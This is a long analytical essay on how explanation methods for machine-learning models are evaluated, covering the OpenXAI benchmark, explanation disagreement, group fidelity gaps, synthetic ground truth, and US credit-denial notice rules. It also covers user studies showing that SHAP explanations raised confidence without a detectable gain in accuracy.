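In *OpenXAI*, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) set out to find which explanation methods do well on which measures, and under what conditions. Their benchmark contains one synthetic dataset and seven real ones, three of them about credit. Each dataset comes with a trained logistic regression and a small neural network. They ran six explanation methods on these models, with random scores as a control, and graded them on eleven measures. Six of the measures compare an explanation with a known correct answer. Two others, PGI and PGU, add noise to the features that the explanation ranks as important and unimportant, respectively. The remaining three measure stability. Researchers can score their own methods with a few lines of code and submit them to public leaderboards.

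For a logistic regression, the known correct answer is the model's coefficients. The table shows results for HELOC, a dataset of 9,871 credit applications from homeowners.

| Method | Rank correlation with the coefficients | PGI (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| LIME | 0.946 | 0.076 |
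| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.045 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.291 | 0.046 |
| Random scores | 0.002 | 0.039 |

The plain gradient was bound to score well, because in a logistic regression the output's sensitivity to a feature is the feature's coefficient multiplied by a number that is the same for every feature. Ranking features by sensitivity therefore always gives the same order as ranking them by coefficient. SHAP ranks them differently because it also takes into account how far the person's value is from the baseline. Its low score mainly shows that it calculates something other than the coefficients, although Agarwal and colleagues say that such findings show how OpenXAI can identify the limitations of existing methods.

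Suppose that at Ana's original bank, applicants' monthly incomes span $10,000, their debt payments $4,000 and their job tenures 30 years. OpenXAI rescales every feature to run from 0 to 1, so each coefficient is the effect of moving from the feature's lowest value to its highest: 100 points for income, 80 for debts and 60 for tenure. OpenXAI therefore treats income, debts, tenure as the correct order for every applicant. Ana's SHAP scores are −10 for income, −6 for tenure and 0 for debts. Although these scores are exact, their ranking by size has a correlation of only 0.5 with the correct one.

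If the data also included one applicant with 45 years in the same job, tenure would be worth 90 points and overtake debts. SHAP's ranking for Ana would then get a perfect score, even though neither the bank's formula nor Ana's finances had changed.

OpenXAI's standard assumes that a good explanation describes how the model responds to a change in each feature. Such an explanation suits a developer checking a model, and it is closer than SHAP to what Ana needs if she wants to know what to change. But it doesn't show why the bank refused her and accepted someone else, because both applicants would get the same list.

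Integrated Gradients got its perfect score because of a software setting. The standard method multiplies each sensitivity by the difference between the input and the baseline, so that the scores add up to the change in output. Agarwal and colleagues turned this multiplication off. With it on and a baseline of zero, the method would have ranked the features of a logistic regression exactly as Gradient × Input does, and its correlation on HELOC would have been 0.291.

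PGI seems to confirm the ranking independently, but it too measures sensitivity, so much of the agreement is built in.

### How the weights decide the winner

OpenXAI reports its measures separately, so a developer who wants a single winner has to combine them. The table below compares two methods on a logistic regression trained on the health records of 3,658 people from the Framingham Heart Study. The instability score is the logarithm of the ratio of the relative change in the explanation to the relative change in the input.

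| Method | Rank correlation with the coefficients (higher is better) | Instability (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 0.991 | 8.95 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.280 | 1.41 |

Suppose she rescales both columns so that random scores get 0 and the best of all the methods gets 1, then averages them. With equal weights, LIME wins by 0.62 to 0.60. If she gives stability 52% of the weight, Gradient × Input wins. If she converts the logarithms back to ordinary numbers before rescaling, LIME wins unless stability has more than 90% of the weight. The data don't determine which weights or scale to use.

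On this model, OpenXAI's version of Integrated Gradients does at least as well as every other method on both measures, so no weighting of the two would rank another method above it. But for the neural network trained on the same records, which method ranks first in stability depends on the formula used. Integrated Gradients explanations change least relative to changes in the input, while plain gradient explanations change least relative to changes in the output.

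### When methods disagree

Many data scientists had encountered conflicting explanations before OpenXAI existed. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed some of them about what counts as a disagreement and turned the answers into measures, such as the share of top features that two explanations have in common. Of those interviewed, 84% said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work. According to Sarpong and Commey, the study covered six methods and four tasks, and the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, which is roughly the level of agreement between Ana's SHAP scores and her bank's coefficients.

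Practitioners in this position have little evidence about which explanation to trust, if any. Krishna and colleagues hoped that principled measures would help people recognise the reliable one. Two of them also worked on OpenXAI, which takes its six measures of correctness from their study but compares an explanation with the coefficients instead of with a second explanation.

Sarpong and Commey argue that two methods can disagree without either being unreliable. Methods calculate different quantities if they differ in how they define a feature's absence, what they compare the input with, or which nearby inputs they count as local, so there is no reason to expect their results to match. Ana's case supports this argument. Each dollar of debt changes her score by many points, but her debts explain none of her shortfall. A developer who knew what each number meant would see no conflict.

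This reply doesn't justify every disagreement. LIME relies on random samples, so two runs can give Ana different main reasons for the same refusal. Both runs estimate the same quantity, so at least one of them is wrong, whatever she wants the explanation for.

Schwarzschild, Dickerson and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, propose training models so that explanation methods agree about them, with an adjustable level of disagreement. They say they make "no normative judgments" in the debate over what explanations are worth, and want to spare stakeholders a frustrating surprise. But some stakeholders, such as auditors, may need to see the disagreement, for example when the two kinds of SHAP score for race differ because a model relies on a proxy.

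### Whom the average leaves out

All of OpenXAI's main scores are averages over many people. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations are equally good for different demographic groups. They used data from finance, healthcare, college admissions and the US justice system, with two kinds of model and four explanation methods. These methods explain a complex model by fitting a simpler one that imitates it, either around one case or across all cases. Fidelity is how closely the simpler model's predictions match those of the complex model.

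They defined two kinds of gap. One averages the difference in fidelity over all pairs of groups, and the other compares the group with the lowest fidelity to the overall average. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% lower than the overall average. The average can easily be high despite such gaps. If a bank's explanations match its model for 95% of 900 men and 75% of 100 women, the overall figure is 93%.

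Balagopalan and colleagues also prove that unequal errors between groups distort an audit. Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, while the imitation approves 60% of men and 50% of women. An auditor who studies the imitation will see a gap of 10 percentage points instead of 20. The missing 10 points equal the difference between the two groups' average errors.

However, errors in opposite directions cancel out in this calculation, so an explanation method can be good enough for an auditor but useless to the people she is trying to protect. If the imitation approves ten women whom the model refused and refuses ten whom it approved, the auditor will see the correct gap, but those twenty women will have explanations for the wrong decision.

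Weighting each group equally when fitting the imitation, or focusing on the worst-served group, reduced the gaps in some settings but did not eliminate them. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore want users to know how large the gaps are. They did not examine combinations of attributes because the samples were too small, so their audit could miss a problem confined to Black women, like the one in Huang and colleagues' example.

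OpenXAI also compares how faithful explanations are for different groups. Agarwal and colleagues found that several methods gave less faithful explanations for one sex than the other, most notably SHAP and Gradient × Input on a dataset about incomes. A small gap alone doesn't make a method good, because random scores would give men and women equally bad explanations. The comparison also depends on how the underlying measure defines faithfulness.

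### The case for a common benchmark

These are problems with particular benchmarks, and most would be worse with no benchmark at all. When researchers each choose their own data, models and settings, nobody can tell from their papers whether one method is better than another. A shared test makes the comparison possible and leaves less room for the hand-picked examples that Dembinsky and colleagues warn about. It also makes criticism easier. Anyone can trace Integrated Gradients' perfect score to one setting because Agarwal and colleagues published all their settings.

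A recent proposal shows how a shared test can correct the impression given by an author's own tests. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) introduces a method that filters a model's sensitivities, keeping the combinations of features to which the model responds most strongly across the training data. On three synthetic tests that Katakam built, the new method had the best rank correlation every time and beat four established methods on most other scores. Katakam then ran the retraining test ROAR on a standard public income dataset, and the new method came last of the five. The differences were small, and Katakam concludes that the methods are practically equal on that dataset, which the synthetic results alone would not have suggested.

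The main advantage of synthetic data is that the right answer can be known. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) use artificial pictures of birds made of separate parts, such as beak, wings and tail. They remove a part and record how much the model's output changes, which gives that part's true importance. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered pictures don't confuse the model as deleted pixels usually do.

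Such a test can catch failures that anyone would want to know about before relying on a method, whether they are a developer, an auditor or a decision subject. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned the birds' outlines into sequences of up to 1,251 numbers and applied explanation methods to a model that classified them. KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate SHAP values, found the relevant parts of the sequences no better than chance. It scored 0.007 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, while the best method scored 0.522.

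But nobody can know the right answer until somebody has defined importance. For tabular data, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues divide each feature's range into 100 steps and measure how much the output changes when the feature drops by one step. This is almost the definition of sensitivity, so the plain gradient scores highest, with a similarity of 0.980 against 0.601 for KernelSHAP. In Katakam's linear test, the true importance is the feature's weight multiplied by the distance of the feature's value from the average. The table applies these definitions to Ana, with tenures again spanning 30 years.

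| Benchmark | Correct order of Ana's features | Rank correlation of the sensitivities | Rank correlation of SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenXAI | income, debts, tenure | 1 | 0.5 |
| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues | income, debts, tenure | 1 | 0.5 |
| Katakam | income, tenure, debts | 0.5 | 1 |

Even when the true importance is known, researchers must choose how to compare a method's output with it. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested six methods on the bird silhouettes. LIME came last when they measured how closely its distribution of importance matched the true one, and first when they measured how well it separated relevant from irrelevant areas. LIME divides a picture into regions before scoring them, so it is good at distinguishing the bird from the background but poor at distributing importance among the bird's parts.

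Another weakness of Katakam's benchmark is that it takes its ground truth from the formula that generated the data, not from the trained network. On the two harder tests, the network classified every training case correctly, including those with deliberately noisy labels, but only about 85% of new cases. It had evidently memorised some noise, so it may rely on features unrelated to the outcome. A method that filters out those features gets a better score even if it describes the network less accurately, much as the smoothed scores did for Ben's bank.

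To limit this problem, Katakam leaves out the 8% to 16% of cases that the network classified wrongly, since it may have used different features to reach a wrong answer. This reasoning is sound, but in lending the omitted cases would include every applicant whom the model wrongly refused, and those applicants have as much reason as anyone to want an accurate explanation.

### Two compromises

Two proposals try to keep the advantages of common standards without imposing one ranking on everybody. The first is the framework that Dembinsky and colleagues call VXAI, for the evaluation of explainable AI. It sorts their 41 groups of measures by the quality they assess, the type of explanation and the context of the evaluation. There are seven qualities:

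- fidelity
- parsimony
- plausibility
- coverage
- continuity
- consistency
- efficiency

How much each criterion matters can depend on the use. For example, a bank that must explain thousands of decisions a minute could value efficiency more than a hospital does. But Dembinsky and colleagues call fidelity the foundation of the entire evaluation.

Fidelity is a sensible minimum requirement, because a false explanation does harm no matter who receives it, even if it is short, stable and plausible. But an explanation can be faithful in more than one way. The plain gradient and SHAP are both faithful to the model Ana's bank uses, though the gradient shows what a change would do and SHAP shows how she differs from the average. Making fidelity the foundation rules out neither, so a user who needs only one of them still has to say which.

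The second proposal, from Gipiškis and Kurasova's *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026), is that researchers who introduce a measure publish a standard form with it. They would state which quality the measure is supposed to capture, what it assumes, when it is known to fail, and how a method could score well without being any better. If the measure conflicts with others, they would also have to say which quality takes priority in the intended use, and why.

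The paper's worked example is a card for the deletion test, which warns that a method could do well by selecting pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural. The paper recommends deletion over insertion when a safety auditor needs to know which features the model can't work without.

A card for OpenXAI's rank correlation would have been useful. Agarwal and colleagues would have had to state under "assumptions" that importance means sensitivity and that the correct ranking is the same for every person. They could have noted under "gaming risk" that any method that returns the coefficients gets a perfect score. A bank's programmer who read this would be less likely to discard SHAP because of its score of 0.291.

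Gipiškis and Kurasova admit that their card doesn't resolve disagreements about which qualities explanations should have. The table compares both proposals with what Hancox-Li and Kumar ask for.

| Demand | VXAI | Evaluation cards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No single standard for every use | Met, except for fidelity | Met |
| A stated purpose | Partly met, if users justify their weights | Met only where measures conflict |
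| A stated user | Not met | Not met |
| Tests with people | Outside its scope | Not required, but the card shows whether the measure involves people |
| A say for the people affected | Not met | Not met |

Both proposals deal better with the complaint that a benchmark imposes one standard on everyone than with the question "desirable to whom?". Gipiškis and Kurasova base their form on model cards, which they describe as documenting what a model does and for whom, but their form has no line for who receives the explanations. Such a line would be easy to add but hard to fill in, because a researcher who invents a measure seldom knows who will receive the explanations or what they will do with them. The bank that writes to Ana knows she will receive its explanation and can find out what she will do with it.

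## US credit denial notices: choosing a measure for a stated purpose

If Ana's bank is in the United States, federal law requires it to explain the refusal, a duty Congress imposed for particular purposes. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Amendments in 1976 required a lender that takes "adverse action", such as refusing an application or closing an account, to give the customer specific reasons or tell her how to get them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must state its "principal reason(s)". Denial notices are therefore a good test of the idea that only technical questions remain once someone has specified an explanation's audience and purpose.

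### What a notice must contain

Ana's bank can't tell her only that she missed its qualifying score, because Regulation B treats that as insufficient. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors in that system, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. A lender that marked Ana down for the age of her car must tell her so, even if she can't see how that relates to repaying a loan.

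These rules largely settle that a notice should explain the model rather than the world. Observational Shapley values can assign importance to a feature the model never uses, and a lender can't name such a feature as its reason for denying credit.

The interpretation doesn't set a number of reasons, though it says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Ana's notice could list only "income" and "length of employment", without mentioning the $800 a month that would have got her the loan.

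Lenders may also choose how to select the reasons. In the interpretation's two examples, a lender finds the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed. Lenders may use any other method that gives substantially similar results to either. Suppose the applicants who only just passed at Ana's original bank earn $3,200 a month on average, pay $300 on their debts and have spent two and a half years in their jobs, which gives them 71 points.

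| Factor | Ana's points | All applicants | Ana's shortfall | Applicants who just passed | Ana's shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 30 | 40 | 10 | 32 | 2 |
| Debt payments | −10 | −10 | 0 | −6 | 4 |
| Job tenure | 2 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

If the bank compares Ana with all applicants, its two main reasons for denying her credit are income and tenure, and her shortfalls are the same size as her SHAP scores. If it compares her with the people who barely passed, the main reasons are debts and tenure. The bank may lawfully send either notice, even though income is the biggest problem in the first and doesn't appear in the second.

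### What the notices are for

*Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a CFPB circular on lenders that use complex algorithms, traces the purposes of the notice requirement to a 1976 Senate report and later court decisions. Congress wanted to deter discrimination, reasoning that lenders would be less willing to discriminate if they knew they had to explain their decisions. It also wanted to educate applicants so that they could improve their credit, and to let them correct decisions based on wrong information. The Senate report also mentions the hope that notices would improve competition among lenders.

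Each of these purposes calls for different information in the same few lines of text. To deter discrimination, a notice has to reveal the lender's real grounds, whether or not the applicant can change them. To educate her, it should point to things she can change and indicate roughly how far she fell short. To help her correct mistakes, it should direct her to any entry that would matter if it were wrong, including entries she can't change, such as the date she opened her first credit card.

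### The law in late 2026

In its 2022 circular, the CFPB said that a lender may not use a model so complex that nobody can identify the reasons for its decisions. It added that explanation methods applied after training only approximate a model, and that a lender must be able to validate the approximation. In 2023 it issued another circular, on the proper use of its sample forms.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. In its withdrawal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the agency said that it would now issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back its enforcement. It didn't criticise the reasoning in either circular, and said the withdrawals weren't necessarily final. The National Consumer Law Center pointed out that the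 statutes, regulations and official interpretations remained unchanged (NCLC, 2025). Ana's bank therefore has the same duty as before, but less reason to fear that the CFPB will enforce it.

A new rule then amended Regulation B itself. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), it took effect on 21 July 2026 and changed the provisions on disparate impact, on discouraging people from applying and on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Disparate impact means that a policy harms a protected group without a legitimate business reason, even if nobody intended it. Shanklin and colleagues note that the rule removed the test for such effects but kept the duty to send notices and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. On 29 October, two organisations sued to overturn the changes. Rouzer (2026),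 in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the centre that helps to represent them, lists the same three changes as the targets of the suit, so the duty to send notices is not in dispute.

Denial notices were never much use against disparate impact. If a bank's formula penalises certain neighbourhoods and so excludes many Black applicants, the bank can truthfully give each of them "neighbourhood" as the reason. Only a comparison between groups would reveal the pattern. Shanklin and colleagues therefore describe the notices as a deterrent aimed mainly at lenders who use a protected characteristic directly.

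### A bank's procedure for choosing reasons

For a simple points system, a lender can find the reasons for a denial by subtraction, as in Ana's table. This is harder when the features interact. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method for models with interacting features. Nair, Feng and colleagues worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for the method. The method has four steps.

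1. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
2. Combine closely correlated features, such as several counts of late payments, into one factor. Otherwise the next step could create applicants unlike any in the data.
3. Switch the factors one at a time from the reference's values to the applicant's and record how much each switch raises the log odds of default. Average the results over every possible order.
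4. Report the factors with the largest averages.

The averages are Shapley values computed against a single reference profile instead of a whole population, so they add up to the difference in log odds between the applicant's profile and the reference profile.

Nair and colleagues tried the method on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers. They trained a neural network on ten features and had it decline anyone with a default risk above 25%. The reference profile took the 75th percentile of each feature and had a risk of only 1.6%. One declined applicant had a risk of 29.4%. The age of her oldest credit account received 59.5% of the difference and her three credit inquiries in the past year received 31.2%. (A credit inquiry occurs when a lender asks for someone's credit history, usually because she has applied for credit.)

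Most of that difference has little to do with the refusal. In log odds, the reference is at −4.12, the cutoff at −1.10 and the applicant at −0.88. She missed approval by 0.22, but the method divides the full 3.24 between her and the reference among her features. About 93% of that is the gap between an exceptionally safe customer and a barely acceptable one. Her three inquiries account for 1.01, or roughly 0.34 each, and the network's response to inquiries was close to linear, so one fewer would probably have been enough for approval. But the notice would list the age of her oldest account first, which she can improve only by waiting.

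Grouping the features changed the main reasons for another declined applicant. When the features were scored separately, his two largest factors were the number of accounts on which he had recently fallen behind and the amount he owed on them. When Nair and colleagues combined the measures of late payment, these became a single reason with 75.7% of the difference, and the age of his oldest account came second with 30.2%. (The shares add up to more than 100% because his balances counted slightly in his favour.) Grouping avoids giving the same reason twice in a notice, but it can also make the reason vaguer, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* points out. If a group of features about revolving credit has a large share, the lender can't tell from that whether to name a high balance, a low limit or the ratio between them, and an applicant looking for a mistake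 needs to know which.

Nair and colleagues also want the model to be monotone where experts expect it, so that more late payments never lower the predicted risk. This is especially useful in notices because the lender doesn't have to say whether a factor raised or lowered the risk. An applicant who reads "number of recent inquiries" will assume that she made too many, which is correct if the model is monotone.

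### Which reference the purposes favour

Shanklin and colleagues conclude from the law and its purposes that the reference should be close to the standard for approval. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving her, and if she wants to qualify next time, she needs to know where she fell short, not how she differs from the bank's best customers. Shanklin and colleagues also cite the official example, which uses applicants who just passed. Nair and colleagues' method allows such a reference, although their illustration uses a much safer one. They report that lenders commonly choose reference values at or near the most favourable end.

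The argument from education is convincing, but the official interpretation supports it less, because the other example compares the applicant with everyone who applied. A lender may therefore use a reference that serves the law's purposes rather badly.

Choosing a reference close to the cutoff also leaves several options. Ana could have reached 70 points with $800 more income, $400 less in debt payments or four more years in her job. If the reference differs from her in only one of these, that factor is her sole reason for refusal. The bank must decide how many dollars are equivalent to a year in a job before it can call one of these profiles the nearest. Using the average of the people who barely passed avoids this decision, but Ana may have no practical way to match that average.

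The notices are also meant to deter discrimination, which further complicates the choice of reference profile. Suppose a bank unlawfully adds a penalty for women. If it compares a rejected woman with a woman who just passed, sex is the same in both profiles and gets a share of zero, however large the penalty. The penalty shows up only if the reference is a man. The profile that best shows her how to qualify matches her on everything she can't change, including her sex, so it would hide the kind of penalty Congress wanted the notice to expose.

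### Two reasons out of four

The purposes give less guidance when factors act jointly. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with four problems. She has a short credit history and high utilisation, meaning she uses a large part of her credit limit. Together these two raise the log odds of default by 4, but either alone adds nothing. Her delinquency (late payment) adds 3 by itself, and her credit inquiries add 2.5.

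As at the AND bank, the two factors divide their joint effect equally, so each has a Shapley share of 2.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log odds if only this factor is corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries, but correcting either of the omitted factors would lower the log odds more than correcting either listed one.

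Suppose the applicant, Dina, missed the cutoff by 3.5, and her card company had reported a balance of $4,500 on a $5,000 limit when she owed $450. The bank would have approved her with the right balance. She reads the notice, which doesn't suggest that she look at her balance. She checks her late payments and inquiries, finds that both entries are correct and gives up.

She might still discover the mistake another way. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if inquiries are among them. Utilisation could be one of those factors. But they explain the credit score rather than the bank's decision, and under the official interpretation the bank must still give its own reasons.

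The bank could also name more reasons. If it named four, Dina would see them all, but with three it would have to break the tie between her history and her utilisation. Real models usually have more factors than a notice has room for, so the bank needs a rule for what to leave out. The result would also change if the bank treated history and utilisation as one factor, which would have a share of 4 and come first.

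Ranking the factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would help Dina but not some other applicants. Suppose the penalty of 4 applied to anyone with a short history, high utilisation or both. An applicant with both would still get the penalty after correcting one, so both factors would score zero and the notice could omit the largest penalty in the decision. Shapley values would still give each factor 2, as at the OR bank.

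Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting doesn't determine which measure to use. Sharing out joint effects avoids counting the same 4 points twice, which is sensible if "principal reasons" are the factors with the largest shares of responsibility, but it picks the wrong factors if they are the ones whose correction would help most. The regulation doesn't define the term either way. Dina could argue that the bank left out a principal reason, since the refusal would not have happened without the high utilisation. The bank could answer that two other factors had larger shares.

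The bank can't resolve this by testing its notices for faithfulness either, because the result depends on the criterion. Shanklin and colleagues prove that picking the features with the largest shares always gives the highest score on a version of faithfulness correlation, one of the eight criteria they rewrote in a common form. Dina's notice would therefore get the highest possible score on that criterion, but not on comprehensiveness, because replacing delinquency and inquiries with the reference's values lowers the log odds by 5.5, while replacing utilisation and delinquency lowers them by 7. Shanklin and colleagues also mention that FinRegLab, a research organisation, used different criteria to test companies' tools for writing notices. A good result in any of these tests would help Dina only if the criterion matched what she needed the notice for.

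### Reasons an applicant cannot act on

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, treat denial notices as one type of "feature-highlighting" explanation. Another type is the counterfactual explanation, which states a change that would have led to a different decision. They argue that the term "principal reason" is so ambiguous that a broad range of these explanations would satisfy the law. But an applicant is likely to read any of them as advice.

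This is often poor advice. The applicant with the 29.4% risk can't make her oldest account older. Ana would have to change jobs to earn more, so if her notice named both income and tenure, she couldn't improve both at once. Nair and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They observe that most reference profiles assume people can improve every factor equally well, and suggest using the nearest approved profile that differs from the applicant's only in features the applicant can change.

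Leaving out factors that applicants can't change would make the notice more useful as advice, but could also make it unlawful. If the age of an account was a principal reason for the denial, the lender has to disclose it even if the applicant can't act on it. This requirement helps applicants correct errors, such as a wrong date for the account. It also helps expose discrimination, because a lender free to omit whatever applicants can't change could omit their race, sex and age.

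A notice could state the actual reasons for denial and, separately, a change that would have led to approval. The regulation doesn't require lenders to describe such a change. It lets them name a factor without saying how it counted, so it requires much less than the purpose of educating applicants would justify.

### Whether the law removes the value judgement

Hancox-Li and Kumar complained that researchers call properties desirable without saying to whom. For denial notices, the answer is applicants, because Congress required the notices mainly for their benefit. That purpose counts against using a reference profile with a 1.6% risk, and the accuracy rules exclude reasons that the model never used. On these points, an engineer can check a bank's method without consulting her own values.

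The choice still involves value judgements, but legislators and regulators made them. Congress decided that applicants' interest in an explanation outweighed lenders' interest in not giving one. The official interpretation lets lenders omit how and why a factor mattered, which saves them work and helps them keep their thresholds secret, but gives applicants less information. When the CFPB withdrew its circulars, it asked whether guidance reduced the burden on companies, which is openly a judgement about whose burdens matter.

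Making such judgements in law has advantages over leaving them in a software default, because people can read them, object to them and vote against those who made them. The regulation and its official interpretation went through public comment, and opponents can challenge changes in court, as they did with the 2026 rule. But enforcement can weaken while the text stays the same, as happened in 2025.

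Congress also stated several purposes without ranking them. When they conflict, or none of them settles the question, someone at the bank chooses the reference, the groups, the number of reasons and the treatment of joint effects. The law doesn't require the bank to tell Dina about these choices, and a bank that expects complaints has an interest in which choices are made.

A regulator could narrow this freedom without prescribing a single formula. It could require lenders to name the factors with the largest shares, plus any other factor whose correction alone would have reversed the decision. Dina's notice would then list all four of her problems, including the balance that her card company got wrong. Long lists would make some notices harder to read, and all applicants would learn a little more about where the cutoff lies, which lenders have so far been allowed to keep to themselves.

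## Fraud analysts and lay users: what benchmark scores predict about people

A longer notice might help Dina find the wrong balance, or it might make the balance harder to spot among reasons she never reads. Only a test with people can show which. Most researchers instead compute scores and assume that explanations with better scores are more useful to people. Two experiments published in 2026 tested parts of this assumption, one with people who reviewed risky cases such as suspected fraud and the other with laypeople.

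### Charts that data scientists trusted

Hancox-Li and Kumar's example of data scientists who trusted charts they couldn't describe comes from *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020). Kaur and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted from US census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Five used SHAP to examine it. The other six had a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature so that people can inspect the curves directly.

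The data contained six problems that data scientists often meet at work. For example, Kaur and colleagues had changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age. Only four participants noticed. One of the others said that age 38 seemed to have the strongest positive influence on income and, though unsure why, decided that it made sense. On average, participants found 2.5 of the problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

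Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the scores on a chart of a single prediction represented, and more than half didn't understand them at all. About half saw charts altered so that the least important features appeared as the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did.

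This is good evidence that people rely on charts they don't understand. But every participant had an explanation tool, so the results don't show whether the charts made them more trusting.

### Eight kinds of SHAP and 3,735 reviews

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets, which covered card fraud, credit, income and maternal health. For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and, except in one condition, an explanation. The explanation was a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, along with short reasons in words. Participants decided whether the case was a risk, said how confident they were, and rated any explanation as clear or confusing.

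The explanations came from eight variants of SHAP, which differed in how they filled in missing features. The table shows six of them. The zero variant sets missing features to zero, and the mean variant sets them to their averages. The marginal and conditional variants use the interventional and observational distributions, respectively. The joint-marginal variant draws each missing feature separately, which breaks all correlations. The counterfactual variant uses altered cases that would get a different prediction.

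| Variant | Deletion score (lower is better) | Odds ratio for clarity | Odds ratio for confidence | Odds ratio for accuracy (± standard error) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0.11 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 ± 0.20 |
| Mean | 0.19 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 ± 0.21 |
| Marginal | 0.16 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 ± 0.14 |
| Joint-marginal | 0.16 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 ± 0.23 |
| Conditional | 0.16 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 ± 0.19 |
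| Counterfactual | 0.20 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 ± 0.20 |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds ratios for clarity compare each variant with the average explanation, and those for confidence and accuracy compare it with no explanation. If participants rated the average explanation clear 70% of the time, a ratio of 0.57 would mean they rated the zero variant clear 57% of the time.

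The zero variant had the best deletion score of the eight variants but the lowest odds of a clear rating. One likely reason for the low odds is that zero is often not a meaningful value in these datasets. No loan applicant is zero years old, and for a feature like occupation, zero is only the code for one category. The joint-marginal variant had the highest odds of a clear rating, even though it too can produce unrealistic combinations of features.

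Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also checked case by case whether an explanation's scores on standard measures predicted the participant's ratings, controlling for case difficulty and the participant's experience. No measure predicted higher ratings of clarity or confidence. Participants tended to report lower confidence when explanations concentrated on fewer features, although many researchers assume that short explanations are easier to use.

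The interface may explain some of this. Participants saw only four bars, whether the case had six features or 54, but the measures used the full list of scores. So an explanation could score well or badly because of features that participants never saw.

### Confidence without a detectable gain in accuracy

No variant reliably made participants more accurate, but the estimates are imprecise. For the conditional variant, the odds ratio of 0.99 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.68 to 1.44. If participants judged 80% of cases correctly without an explanation, their accuracy with conditional explanations could plausibly be from 73% to 85%. The experiment therefore can't rule out a change of five percentage points in either direction, which a company that reviews thousands of payments a day would care about.

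The effect on confidence is clearer. The conditional variant had an odds ratio of 1.58, with an interval of roughly 1.23 to 2.02, so conditional explanations very probably made participants more confident. The ratio was only 1.11 for the marginal variant and 1.02 for another variant that the table omits, so Oliveira e Silva and colleagues overstate the result when they write that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence".

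Participants' confidence also rose most with the two variants that were approximated worst. To produce explanations quickly, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained networks to imitate a slower standard method of estimating each variant. The networks picked the same top feature as the standard method 90% of the time for the zero variant, 63% for the conditional variant and 53% for the counterfactual variant. Some of the differences between variants may therefore come from the imitation rather than from how each variant fills in missing features.

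Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a severe risk of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. That report describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI system's suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a favourable attitude to AI.

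Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a reason to look for automation bias, but establishing it would require evidence that participants accepted the model's mistakes more often with an explanation than without one. Participants were much less accurate when the model's score was far from the truth, but those cases may have been harder. Higher confidence could even be an improvement for an analyst who is usually right but doubts herself too much.

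The professionals may also behave differently from the other 32 participants, because people with nothing at stake have little reason to check what a model tells them. According to the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine user studies found automation bias and four did not. All four gave experts a task from their own work, and the studies that did find bias under similar conditions had much weaker evidence of it.

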